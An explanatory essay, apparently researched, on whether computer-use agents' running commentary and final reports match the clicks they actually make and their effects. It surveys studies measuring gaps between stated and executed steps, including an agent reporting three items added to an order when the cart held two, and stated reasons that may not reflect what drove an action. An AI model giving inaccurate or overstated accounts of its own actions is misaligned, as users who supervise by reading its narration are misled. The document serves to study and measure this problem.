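# Whether computer-use agents do what their running commentary says

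## What a computer-use agent does and what it says while doing it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen interface. A user asks for something, such as a purchase or a completed form, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls in a browser or on a desktop or phone until it stops and reports back. Most also produce a running commentary. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine agents that companies and research groups announced in 2024 and 2025, and lists what such an agent might tell its user. The list includes a description of the action, the agent's thoughts, the next action, a confirmation that the last step ran, and a notice of success or failure at the end.

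Text of this kind is the agent's narration. A user who looks away while the agent works must rely mostly on the narration to know what the agent did. Whether it is true depends on how the agent produces its text and its clicks, which are less closely connected than a reader might suppose.

### One step of the loop

The agent works in steps. At the start of each step, the model receives the user's request, some record of what has happened so far, and a screenshot. It returns text and a structured action, which is a command with a name and a few parameters. A separate program, which the developer writes and runs, carries out the command and takes a new screenshot, and the next step begins.

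Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide to screen control with the company's Claude models, gives an example in which the user asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Claude's reply contains the sentence "I'll open the web browser to find a picture of a cat", followed by a command to left-click at the point (512, 742) and a request for a screenshot. The click command specifies only a position, so it opens the browser only if the browser's icon is at that point on the screen. Turning "the browser icon" into a position is a separate task, called grounding, and the agent can fail at it even when its sentence is sensible.

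Some agents work from text instead of pictures. In its developer guide, OpenAI also offers browser tools that give the model a page's text and a list of its controls. With these tools, a click command can identify a control by its label, such as "Create badge", instead of its position, which makes the command much easier to compare with a sentence of the agent's commentary.

In either arrangement the model only requests actions. Google describes the same loop for its Gemini models and calls the model's output a "suggested" function call. OpenAI's format marks a call "completed" once the model has finished generating it, but the guide warns that the developer's program still has to execute the call. A developer who showed that status directly to users would be reporting actions that had not yet happened.

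The model can also receive very little information after it acts. Anthropic's guide says that a short text such as "OK" is enough after a click or a keystroke. This means only that the program ran the command without an error. The model has to look at a later screenshot to learn how the application responded, and Anthropic cautions that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking.

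Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, a study of phone agents, write one step as a probability:

P(cₙ, aₙ | I, Hₙ, oₙ)

Here cₙ is the reasoning text at step n, aₙ the action, I the user's instruction, Hₙ the history (which some agents leave empty) and oₙ the current screenshot. Text and action are both outputs. When the text comes first, the expression splits into P(cₙ | I, Hₙ, oₙ) × P(aₙ | cₙ, I, Hₙ, oₙ). In the second factor, the text affects only the probability of the action. A sentence about the "Add to cart" button can make a click on that button very likely but not certain, because the system predicts the action rather than deriving it from the sentence by a rule.

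### Who writes the text

A user may see four kinds of text: reasoning, captions for single steps, summaries of several steps, and a final report. They often look alike on screen, but different authors write them at different times.

Reasoning text is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Users of Claude never see the original. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, a different model summarizes the reasoning, and the acting model never receives the summary. A panel labelled "thinking" may therefore show that summary instead of the acting model's own words. Recent Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it.

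A step caption is the line that accompanies a single action. The acting model may write it as ordinary text just before the command, like the sentence about the cat. Several recent Claude models can also write a "progress update", a note telling the person watching what the model has just found and what it will do next. The model can write at most one immediately before each command and can skip any of them. Anthropic reports that these models write fewer in long chains of actions. The model gets its full note back on the next turn, but the user sees a summary, normally a sentence or two, which could leave out a qualification.

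Ordinary code can also produce captions by inserting details of the command into a fixed phrase. The sample program in Anthropic's screen-control guide replies to the model with "clicked at" followed by the coordinates, and an interface could show the same line to a user. This kind of caption won't mention a browser icon that isn't there, but it also doesn't tell the reader what was under the pointer. It is only as reliable as the code around it. The sample function, a stub for developers to complete, returns "clicked at" without clicking anything.

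The best open example of the longer texts is Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype whose code is public. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents. WebSurfer operates the browser. It can take several actions per request, then returns a message listing them, with a screenshot of the current page. The Orchestrator holds the plan, judges after each round whether the current step is complete, and writes the final answer. The interface groups the actions of each plan step under a banner and collapses them once the step is complete. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a set of user studies of this interface, describes what remains visible as a summary of each group of actions.

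Magentic-UI's final report is therefore written by the Orchestrator, which didn't do the clicking. The Orchestrator depends on what WebSurfer sent back, so an error in that message can end up in the report. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* explains that Microsoft's successor system also assigns orchestration and computer use to separate models.

In a single-model agent, the final report is the last thing the model writes. Anthropic's sample loop ends when Claude replies without requesting another command, and the code treats that as completion of the task. OpenAI's sample loop skips messages labeled "commentary" and stops at the first other message that comes with no command. Both loops detect that the model has stopped requesting commands, but not whether the task was done, such as whether the kettle is in the cart. OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome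 as well as the model's final answer. In one of its demonstrations, the script reads a parcel locker number from the page and prints it as "Verified pickup details" above the model's answer.

### Four records of "adding the item to the cart"

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a blue kettle in a shopping cart. The decisive step could leave four records: the caption, the command the program sent, the state of the cart afterwards, and the final report. In each row of the table after the first, exactly one pair of neighbouring records disagrees.

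| Where the break lies | Caption | Command sent | Cart afterwards | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | "Adding the blue kettle to your cart" | Click on "Add to cart" | One blue kettle | "The blue kettle is in your cart" |
| Caption and command | "Adding the blue kettle to your cart" | Click on "Add to wish list" | Empty | "The kettle went to your wish list; your cart is empty" |
| Command and effect | "Adding the blue kettle to your cart" | Click on "Add to cart" | Empty, because the shop wants a size first | "The shop did not accept the kettle; your cart is empty" |
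| Effect and report | "Adding the blue kettle to your cart" | Click on "Add to cart" | One blue kettle | "Two blue kettles are in your cart" |

Different breaks take different evidence to find. A wrong click can be found only by comparing the command with the screenshot the model was using, since coordinates like (812, 446) don't show what was clicked. A click that had no effect looks correct in a list of commands and can be found only by checking the cart, as can a wrong report.

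Comparing the caption with the final report is easy but nearly worthless as a check on what the agent did. The two can agree even when the cart is empty, because a model that never looked at the cart may well repeat at the end what it announced at the start. They can also disagree when the report is accurate, as in the second and third rows, where the caption turned out to be false and the model corrected it in the final report.

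In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, Magentic-UI's text listed three food items as added to an order, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

The example so far pairs one sentence with one click, but a sentence often covers several clicks. An agent might write "I chose blue, set the quantity to two and added the kettle to the cart" when it had clicked the quantity button before the page finished loading, so the quantity stayed at one. The sentence is true of the first and third clicks but false of the second. Anyone marking it right or wrong has to break it into separate claims first.

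In current products, models often describe actions before carrying them out. Claude can return a batch of commands in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The screenshot usually comes last, so the model sees the screen only as it is at the end of the batch and receives just an "OK" for each earlier step. Anthropic instructs developers that if one command fails, their program should skip the rest and answer each skipped command with "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." By then, the user's screen may already show a sentence, written before the batch, that describes commands that never ran.

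OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the interface by writing code, so one call can contain many actions, loops and conditions. A caption such as "removing the duplicates from the cart" might stand for no clicks or for forty, depending on what the script found when it ran.

An approval step can also prevent an agent from doing what it has announced. Magentic-UI requires the user's approval for any action that its developers have marked as always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and uses a second model to determine whether doubtful cases need approval. If the user refuses an upload, a caption that already reads "Uploading the file" is false unless something corrects it.

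### Faithful narration

Narration is faithful when it accurately states the agent's actions and their effects and leaves out nothing important. This applies to statements about the future as well as the past. "I'll add the kettle" is a prediction, and it comes true if the agent's next command is to add the kettle and the kettle ends up in the cart. "The kettle is in your cart" is false if the agent clicked correctly but the shop didn't add the kettle.

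The clause about omission is the hard part. Users don't want a line for every scroll, and listing them all would make the important actions harder to notice. But suppose the agent also clicked "Accept" on a box that signed the user up for marketing calls. "Adding the blue kettle to your cart" would then be true but misleading, because it leaves out the sign-up.

The approval rules that Mozannar and colleagues describe suggest one way to decide what an agent's narration must mention. They sort actions into those that are always irreversible, those that may be (clicking a button) and those that never are (scrolling a page). An agent could at least be required to mention every action in the first group. But the rules are meant for deciding when to interrupt a user, and they fit narration imperfectly. A second kettle in the cart, for example, is easy to remove, but the user would certainly want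 to know about it. A better test is probably whether knowing the missing fact would change what the user does next, so the threshold depends on the task.

A model that says nothing about one step has not necessarily omitted anything. It has made no false statement, and a later summary or the final report may supply the fact. To be fair, omissions should be judged against everything the user had received by the time they had to act on the information.

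None of this covers the agent's reasons. If an agent says "I'm adding the blue kettle because it has the best reviews," a command record and a look at the cart can show whether it added the kettle, but no screenshot can show whether the reviews led the model to choose it. The model may have picked the first result on the page and offered the reviews as a better-sounding reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several earlier works for the general point that explanations from generative AI may not match the underlying process.

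An agent's claims about its action and its reason can be false independently. An agent that says it chose a product by its reviews and added it to the cart is right about the action but wrong about the reason if it just took the first result. It is right about the reason but wrong about the action if it chose by reviews and then clicked the wish-list button. Testing a stated reason requires experiments on the model, such as altering the text to see whether the action changes with it.

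The word "faithful" has other meanings elsewhere in this literature. Dong and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to the user's intentions from faithfulness to the agent's own decision-making. An agent that buys a red kettle by mistake and reports that it bought a red kettle has not done what the user intended, but its narration is still faithful.

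## How the match between words and actions is measured

Most tests of computer-use agents ignore the commentary. For each step, a benchmark stores a screenshot and the action a person took there, and a program checks whether the agent chose the same action. An agent that picks the red kettle instead of the blue one fails whether or not it says it picked the red one. To check whether the commentary is true, researchers first have to decide which action its free-form text describes, and the published figures depend heavily on how they decide.

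### Two scores for each step

Dong and colleagues score the action and the text separately, both against the action the person took. Call that reference action a*ₙ, where n is the number of the step. Exact match (EM) concerns the action aₙ that the agent issued:

EMₙ = 1 if aₙ = a*ₙ, otherwise 0

The type of action (a click, a scroll, some typing) has to match, and so do its details, such as the position or the typed words. Ground-truth alignment (GTA) concerns the reasoning text cₙ:

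GTAₙ = 1 if f(cₙ) = a*ₙ, otherwise 0

Here f(cₙ) is the action that the text implies. A sentence like "I need to open the menu" contains no coordinates, so something has to translate it into an action. For this job Dong and colleagues use AgentCPM-GUI-8B, an open phone agent with eight billion parameters, and call it the evaluator:

f(cₙ) = argmaxₐ P(a | cₙ, Hₙ, oₙ)

The evaluator receives the text, the history Hₙ and the screenshot oₙ, and returns the action it gives the highest probability. It needs the screenshot because a phrase like "click the confirm button below" doesn't by itself specify where to click.

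Each step then falls into one of four cells:

| | Text implies the reference action | Text implies another action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent performs the reference action | Both right | Reasoning gap |
| Agent performs another action | Execution gap | Both wrong |

The execution gap (EG) and the reasoning gap (RG) are the shares of all steps that fall into those two cells. Steps where both are right count towards both average scores, so GTA − EM = EG − RG. If a model's GTA is higher than its EM, its execution gap is larger than its reasoning gap.

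The execution gap is more dangerous than the reasoning gap for someone who supervises an agent by reading its commentary. The commentary describes the step the reader would want, so the reader can't tell from it that the agent did something else. In a reasoning gap, the task moves forward correctly, but the reader gets a wrong idea of how.

Some reasoning gaps are trivial. Dong and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to hear news podcasts in the New York Times app. The agent's text says it will click the back button in the top left corner, but the agent presses the phone's own back key, as the person had done. Both would normally lead to the same place, but they are different action types, so the strict matching rule counts the step as a gap.

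### Results on three phone benchmarks

The study covers six models from three families (AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl). It tests them on three sets of recorded phone tasks: AITZ (4,724 steps), CAGUI (4,516 steps in Chinese apps) and AndroidControl (10,161 steps).

GTA was higher than EM in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Dong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a correctly described step into a correct command, particularly on unfamiliar screens. The execution gap ranged from 2.3% of steps (AgentCPM-GUI-8B on CAGUI) to 21.8% (GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI), and the reasoning gap from 2.1% to 10.6%. The reasoning gap was larger in the other four combinations, which Dong and colleagues attribute to shortcuts from screen to action that the models learned in training.

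The pattern is a little less clear than the count of 14 suggests. In one of the 14 combinations, UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AndroidControl, the two scores differ by only 0.12 percentage points. The combinations also aren't independent evidence, since several of the models are versions of one another.

Dividing by all steps, rather than only the steps the agent got wrong, also makes the execution gap look smaller. GUI-Owl-7B chose the wrong action on 39% of CAGUI steps. The evaluator judged that the text implied the right action in 56% of those cases (21.75 out of 39.00), so a person reading only the commentary would have seen nothing wrong in them.

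Dong and colleagues also compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl. They report that both gaps shrink as models grow, but that execution gaps still exceed 10% at 72 billion. However, their results table lists an execution gap of about 9.2% for the 7-billion models on the same benchmark, which contradicts the reported trend if the scoring was the same. It seems safe to say that increasing size did not remove the gap, but how fast the gap shrinks is unclear. All of these are open models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages may not carry over to the commercial agents of late 2026.

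### From the gaps to a mismatch rate

Neither gap measures how often the text implies one action while the agent performs another. Every step in an execution gap or a reasoning gap is a mismatch, because exactly one of the text and the action equals the reference. Every step where both are right is a match. But a step where both are wrong could be either, because two wrong actions can be the same or different.

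In another of the paper's cases, the user asks for the best-rated table lamp on a shop's site. The agent writes that it will close a pop-up first, then clicks at (864, 488), while the person had clicked at (596, 56). Text and action both differ from the reference, so both scores are zero. If the click landed on the pop-up's close button, the agent did what it said it would, but the scores don't record where the click landed in relation to the button.

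The mismatch rate therefore has a floor and a ceiling:

EG + RG ≤ mismatch rate ≤ EG + RG + share of steps where both are wrong

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, text and action are both right on 700 steps and both wrong on 140, while 120 steps are execution gaps and 40 are reasoning gaps. EM is 74% and GTA is 82%. The scores cannot show how often the text matched the action on the 140 doubly wrong steps, so the mismatch rate could be anywhere from 16% (160 steps), if they all matched, to 30% (300 steps), if none did.

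When an agent takes a wrong action, a user who reads the commentary attentively can step in if it names that action, but will be misled if it names a different one.

The table gives these bounds for the three models whose texts Dong and colleagues also had people check. The floor and ceiling are calculated from their scores. The last column gives the share of human-checked texts on which the evaluator disagreed with the human labels.

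| Model | Benchmark | EG (%) | RG (%) | Mismatch floor (%) | Mismatch ceiling (%) | Evaluator error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | AITZ | 3.51 | 9.38 | 12.9 | 33.1 | 22.6 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | CAGUI | 2.28 | 8.13 | 10.4 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | AndroidControl | 8.68 | 3.41 | 12.1 | 34.2 | 11.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AITZ | 11.85 | 4.69 | 16.5 | 45.8 | 13.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | CAGUI | 15.32 | 2.06 | 17.4 | 33.6 | 10.1 |
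| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidControl | 5.53 | 5.41 | 10.9 | 29.3 | 7.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | AITZ | 10.29 | 5.12 | 15.4 | 44.1 | 16.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | CAGUI | 21.75 | 2.88 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 21.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | AndroidControl | 12.31 | 4.74 | 17.1 | 39.5 | 6.2 |

### How far to trust the evaluator

The floor's accuracy depends on how well the evaluator reads the text. To test this, Dong and colleagues drew 1,800 samples, 200 for each row of the table, and had two people label each one. The researchers kept the 1,431 samples on which both people gave the same definite answer. The evaluator agreed with the human label on 1,231 of those, or 86%. It would probably do worse on the 369 discarded samples, which include the texts people found hard to read.

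An evaluator error rate of 14% is large compared with the gaps. If an agent's text always matched its action, an evaluator that misjudged 14% of the texts would still report gaps on 14% of the steps, because each misjudgment moves a step from "both right" to "reasoning gap", or from "both wrong" to "execution gap". In three rows of the table, the evaluator's error rate is higher than the whole mismatch floor, so nobody can tell how much of the gap in those rows is real. Subtracting the error rate from the floor wouldn't give the true rate, because errors can also hide real gaps and the human-checked sample has a somewhat different mix of actions from the full benchmarks. The most reliable row is GUI-Owl-7B on AndroidControl, with a floor of 17% and an evaluator error rate of 6%.

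The evaluator might also find the right action without using the text. If a pop-up covers the screen and has one obvious close button, a competent phone agent would probably click it regardless of the text. The evaluator doesn't see the user's request, which makes guessing harder, but the text and the history often reveal the task. When the evaluator guesses correctly, it credits a vague or mistaken text with the right action. This inflates the execution gap when the agent failed and hides a reasoning gap when the agent succeeded, which biases the results toward the paper's main finding.

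A simple control would be to run the evaluator on the same screens with the text removed, or replaced by the text of another step, and count how often it still gives the reference action. The paper doesn't report such a control. The human check is not a full substitute, because the annotators could see the correct action while they judged the text, which may have made them more lenient toward vague sentences.

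The evaluator is also one of the models under test. It agreed with the human labels least often on texts from its own family, AgentCPM-GUI (83%, compared with 85% for GUI-Owl-7B and 90% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B). This makes bias towards that family less of a concern, but it doesn't rule out tendencies the models share, such as choosing an action directly from the screen.

### A poker study in which the mismatch nearly vanished

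Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em in a simulator, where the action is always fold, check, call or raise. In some prompts, Wang told the model to reason freely, then write its decision on a labelled line, then send the action. Wang could then extract the decision either with a parser that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and kept the last match, or by reading the labelled line.

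Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to contradict itself on 26.4% of decisions with the phrase parser and 0.7% with the labelled line. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 22.0% to 1.8%. The parser often picked a move that the model had considered and rejected, because a player thinking aloud mentions several moves before settling on one. The parser also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

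The warning about parsers also applies to screens. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to do what they plan, uses keyword rules to compare phone agents' reasoning with their actions, and describes the same kind of error. If the text mentions an app's "Home" tab, the rules can read it as the phone's Home key. If the text ends with a remark about a later step, the rules can pick that step instead of the click the agent planned to make now.

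Wang's very low mismatch rate carries over less well to screens. A poker model only has to repeat one of four words, and that word is the complete action. An agent that writes "Click Confirm" still has to locate the button on the screen. A labelled line would make clear which button the agent meant, but the agent might still click the wrong one. The dependable part of Wang's result for screens is that models rarely announce one type of action and issue another when they write the announcement in a fixed form immediately before the command. Even that would need testing with more than four actions to choose from.

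Checking only a labelled decision line also leaves the reasoning before it untested. In a separate run, Wang made Haiku write out its estimated chance of winning, the odds it was being offered, a rule for deciding, and its decision. In one logged case, the numbers and rule clearly implied a raise, but the decision line read "call", and the model called. This case would pass the check because the decision line matched the action. Haiku broke its stated rule like this in 11.3% of the decisions that Wang could fully parse.

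Measurements of whether reasoning text is honest about its influences also depend on the classifier used. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tested whether models admit to using a hint planted in a question, which concerns their reasons rather than screen actions. Three classifiers gave overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% on the same data, and one model ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. Small differences in mismatch rates between screen-agent papers that use different evaluators are therefore weak evidence that one agent is more truthful than another.

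### Judging the match directly

The bounds are wide because Dong and colleagues compare the text and the action only through the reference. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, compare the two directly. They give an agent's reasoning text to three other models, GUI-Owl-32B, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and UI-Venus-Navi-72B. Each model produces an action 32 times, and its most frequent answer becomes its vote. The step counts as consistent if the majority vote matches what the agent did.

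To check the method, Qu and colleagues picked 648 steps by hand, half of them consistent and half not. The three models' vote was right on 89.8% of them. It missed 15 of the 324 mismatches and wrongly flagged 51 of the 324 consistent steps. The best single model was right on 88.0%, so combining three helped only slightly.

They then applied the vote to 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B:

| | Text and action match | Text and action differ |
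|---|---|---|
| Action correct | 5,531 | 456 |
| Action wrong | 1,976 | 2,037 |

The vote found a mismatch on 2,493 steps, or 24.9%. This rate lies between the floor and the ceiling for the same model on all three of Dong and colleagues' benchmarks. The bottom row shows that when the agent did the wrong thing, its text matched the action about half the time, which the earlier scores couldn't show. Steps were correct 73.7% of the time when the text and action matched, and 18.3% of the time when they didn't. A mismatch is therefore a strong sign that something has gone wrong with the task, as well as a problem for anyone reading the commentary.

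The 24.9% still needs correcting for the judges' own errors. The vote raised a false alarm on 15.7% of the consistent test cases and caught 95.4% of the real mismatches. If both rates held for the 10,000 steps, the true mismatch rate p would satisfy

0.249 = 0.954p + 0.157(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 11.5%. More than half of the reported mismatches would then be false alarms.

But the false-alarm rate can't have been 15.7% on every kind of step. When the agent's action was correct, the vote flagged a mismatch on only 7.6% of steps (456 of 5,987), and that figure includes real mismatches as well as false alarms. The hand-picked consistent cases must have been harder to judge than these ordinary steps. If the false-alarm rate were 7.6% everywhere, the same equation would give a true mismatch rate of about 20%. For this one model, the evidence can only narrow the true rate to between roughly 11%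 and 25%.

Qu and colleagues also sorted 108 of the inconsistent steps by what went wrong. In 66 of them (61.1%), the agent used the wrong type of action, for example scrolling when the text called for a click. In 40 (37.0%), it used the type of action it had described but on the wrong target. The other two were invalid actions.

Cai and colleagues found a very different mix of mismatches in their baseline, a nine-billion-parameter model they had trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct actions. Using their rules, they could check 8,218 of the model's steps on AndroidControl, and they found mismatches in 1,339 (16.3%). Of these, 96% were in the type of action or the direction of a scroll, and only 19 involved the position of a click.

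The likely reason is the rules, not the agent. They compare positions only when the reasoning text contains coordinates, and they allow a distance of up to 14% of the screen's diagonal. On a 1080-by-2400-pixel phone screen, that is about 370 pixels, a third of the screen's width. An agent that wrote "tap Confirm" and tapped Cancel would pass. *HalluClear*, a 2026 catalogue of agent errors, includes cases where the coordinates in the reasoning differ from those in the command, and rules of this kind can catch only the large differences. Cai and colleagues present their score as a proxy that works at scale and support it with small sets of steps that people checked against the screenshots.

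Vague text is a problem for all of these methods. Dong and colleagues' evaluator uses the screen to fill in what the text leaves out. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reward an agent during training when its action fits its reasoning, and they give vague text a neutral score. Cai and colleagues leave out any step where their rules find no action in the text, which makes their improvement look larger. Their training method raised consistency from 83.7% to 89.7% of the steps that the rules could judge, but the number of such steps fell from 8,218 to 7,852. As a share of all 8,444 steps, consistent steps rose only from 81.5% to 83.4%. A developer who tracked consistency only among the judged steps could raise it by making the agent say less.

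### Mismatches over a whole run

Users experience whole tasks and not single steps, so even a low rate per step matters. If each step has a probability p of a mismatch, and steps are independent, the chance of at least one mismatch in k steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a mismatch rate of 2% per step, far below the phone agents' rates, 45% of 30-step runs would contain at least one mismatch. The phone datasets that Qu and colleagues compare average between 5 and 15 steps per task, so 10% to 26% of runs of those lengths would contain one at the same rate. At 11.5% per step, the lowest estimate above for GUI-Owl-7B, 84% of 15-step runs would contain a mismatch. Desktop tasks can be much longer. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates computer-use agents step by step, describes runs of hundreds of steps. At 2% per step, 87% of 100-step runs would contain a mismatch.

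The assumption that mismatches occur independently is convenient but probably false. Suppose 1,000 runs of 30 steps contain 600 mismatches, which is again 2% of steps. If the mismatches were independent, about 455 runs would contain at least one. If every affected run had ten mismatches, 60 runs would be affected, and if no run had more than one, 600 would be. The rate per step is the same in all three cases, but a user's chance of seeing a false line of commentary in a given run ranges from 6% to 60%.

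False statements in the commentary seem more likely to cluster than to be spread evenly. *MobiFlow* (2026), a test of phone agents on real apps, describes models that failed to open a new page and carried on as if they were already on it. One such failure can make a series of later statements false.

The benchmark figures can't show how common such series are. In the tests by Qu and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, every step starts from a screenshot recorded while a person did the task correctly, so the agent's earlier mistakes don't change what it sees next. A recorded screen also can't respond to a click, so these rates show whether the agent's words match its command, but not whether the command had the effect the agent described.

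## When the agent states the right step and performs another

After an agent writes "click Confirm", it has to find the button, express its location in a form a program can use, and get the click to the application while the button is still there. The execution gaps measured on phone agents show only that a step failed, and finding out which one requires following individual clicks.

### From a sentence to an element

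The path is easiest to see in SeeAct, a web agent from early 2024 that used OpenAI's GPT-4V model and called it twice for each step. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, a later paper on attacks against web agents, write the two calls as

yₙ = π₁(q, Hₙ, xₙ)

aₙ₊₁ = π₂(q, Hₙ, xₙ, yₙ, eₙ)

The first call, π₁, takes the user's task q, the earlier actions Hₙ and a screenshot xₙ, and describes the next action in words (yₙ). The second call, π₂, takes all of that plus the description and the page's HTML eₙ, and returns the browser command. A user who read only yₙ would know which action the first call chose, but not whether the second call's command matched it.

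*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), which introduced SeeAct, reports a 50% success rate on live websites when an oracle reliably picked the page element the agent had described. The best automatic methods for picking the element fell 20 to 25% short of the oracle. GPT-4V is long out of date, but the comparison shows how much an agent could lose after describing the right step.

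A separate grounding stage can at least return no match. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, describe a run in which SeeAct needed a table column named "topics" that was visible only after scrolling the table sideways. The agent repeatedly concluded that no candidate matched, and it stopped without taking the step it had described or clicking the wrong element.

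Many newer models write the sentence and the coordinates in a single output, with no separate search that could fail to find the target. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen in a task in LibreOffice Impress, a slide editor. Two lines of code have the same comment, "click the Slide Transition icon on the right", but one clicks at (1888, 438) and the other at (1614, 489), about 280 pixels away. Only one click hits the icon, and a reader couldn't tell which from the comments.

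In both lines the comment also comes after the coordinates. Models write their output from start to finish, so the comment labels a position the model had already written and can't have guided the click.

### A click that misses the named target

To measure how often such misses occur in whole tasks, Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on 316 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 50 browser tasks from the WebForge benchmark, with at most 50 steps per task. A language model then read the failed runs and labelled the causes. It could label a failure a "grounding error" only if the agent's reasoning named the correct target and the action missed it, so the label is closely related to the execution gap.

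The judge found grounding errors in 27.5% of the OSWorld tasks and 70.0% of the WebForge tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the many small, densely packed targets on web pages.

These are shares of tasks, not clicks. One missed click in 50 steps is enough for a task to get the label, and a task can have several labels. The judge found that the agent misunderstood the task or its progress in 82.6% of OSWorld tasks, so grounding was far from its biggest problem. The agent also completed only 18.3% of tasks on OSWorld and 2.0% on WebForge.

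One result suggests that an agent can complete more tasks while clicking less accurately. When Choi and colleagues gave the agent full screenshots from earlier successful runs as examples, its success rate on OSWorld rose to 20.4%, but grounding errors also rose, to 36.1% of tasks. They think the extra screenshots distracted the model from small details. Another possible reason is that a miss counts as a grounding error only when the agent has named the right target, so an agent that plans better has more chances to make one. With small cropped images chosen to fit the current part of the task, the agent succeeded more often (27.2%) and made grounding errors in fewer tasks (22.5%).

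When an agent misses its target, a click on an empty part of the window usually does nothing, but a click on a neighbouring button does something the agent never mentioned. *ConClick* (2026) measured where missed clicks landed for four models with seven or eight billion parameters on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test in which a model has to point at a described target in a screenshot of a crowded professional application. Between 33% and 44% of all clicks missed the target but landed inside another interface element, and these made up 64% to 85% of the misses.

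Some clicks that a benchmark counts as misses are harmless. Most tests accept only clicks inside a single box drawn around the target, but clicking the label next to a checkbox also ticks it. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, count a click as correct if it has the same outcome as a click on the target. This raised scores on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Their rule is better for judging commentary, because an agent that says "I'll tick the box" and then clicks the label has done what it said.

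### Faults in the program that moves the mouse

The model can also name the right button and give the right position, but the surrounding program can send the click somewhere else. Shao and colleagues searched for faults of this kind in 40 open-source agents. They selected 208 candidates from about 2,000 bug reports and confirmed 99 defects by checking developers' fixes or running the agents, with 62 tasks repeated 20 times each. They then looked for each defect in the other 39 agents. Counting every case they could reproduce brought the total to 335 failures in 11 patterns. Incorrect results occurred in 86.6% of the failures, and 119 produced wrong behaviour without any signal that stopped the run.

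The individual traces are more useful here than the totals. The 335 failures are a count of bugs, which doesn't show how often a user would encounter one. Searching every agent for mistakes already found elsewhere favours mistakes that are easy to recognise. The collection also includes problems that have little to do with commentary, such as pages too long for the model to read.

One of them concerns scale. Clevrr-Computer, a desktop agent, has a tool that tells the model how large the screen is, and the tool always reports 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real display. If a model works in one coordinate system and the mouse in another, the program has to convert:

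x on the display = x from the model × (real width ÷ width the model assumed)

and likewise for the height. Suppose the display is 2560 by 1440 and the Confirm button is at (2000, 1200). In a picture shrunk to 1920 by 1080, the button appears at (1500, 900), and a model that grounds perfectly will return those numbers. If the program passes them on unconverted, the click lands 500 pixels too far left and 300 pixels too high. The error grows with the distance from the top left corner. A menu in that corner might work every time, while a Confirm button at the bottom right never does, and the agent's sentences would look equally reasonable in both cases.

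Rounding can also shift a click slightly. UI-TARS-desktop, another desktop agent, is written partly in JavaScript, which rounds 612.5 up to 613, and partly in Python, which rounds it to the nearest even number, 612. This one-pixel difference matters only at the very edge of a control.

The same agent keeps a small transparent status window on top of the desktop while it works. In one run, it typed a WhatsApp greeting correctly, then clicked the right coordinates for the send button. The status window was in front of the button, so the operating system delivered the click to that window and the message was never sent.

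Some programs change the model's command before carrying it out. When asked to scroll 200 pixels, autoMate silently substituted a system value and scrolled 500. In pywinassistant, a Windows agent, a component expanded a short search query into irrelevant text, then typed that text. Commentary that said "searching for" followed by the short query would correctly describe the model's request but not what the agent typed.

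In all of these cases, the agent's text matches the command in the model's output, so the phone agents' mismatch rates would not include them.

### Targets that are not on the screen

In some agents, a program numbers the controls it detects on the screen, and the model picks one by number instead of giving coordinates. Shao and colleagues show AppAgent, a phone agent, issuing the command tap(70) on a screen where the program had detected only 66 controls, which crashed the program. The number might have come from an earlier screen with a longer list, or the model might have made it up.

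A crash is a fairly good outcome because it is hard to overlook. An old number is more dangerous when it now labels a different element. If 12 was "Confirm" on the last screen and is "Cancel" on this one, an agent that reuses the old number will write "tap Confirm" and cancel the order without triggering an error.

A model can also issue a command for a control that was never on the page. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites. One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a used-car site. The model issued a command to type into a search box, but the page had none. It could have clicked the "Shop" link at the top instead.

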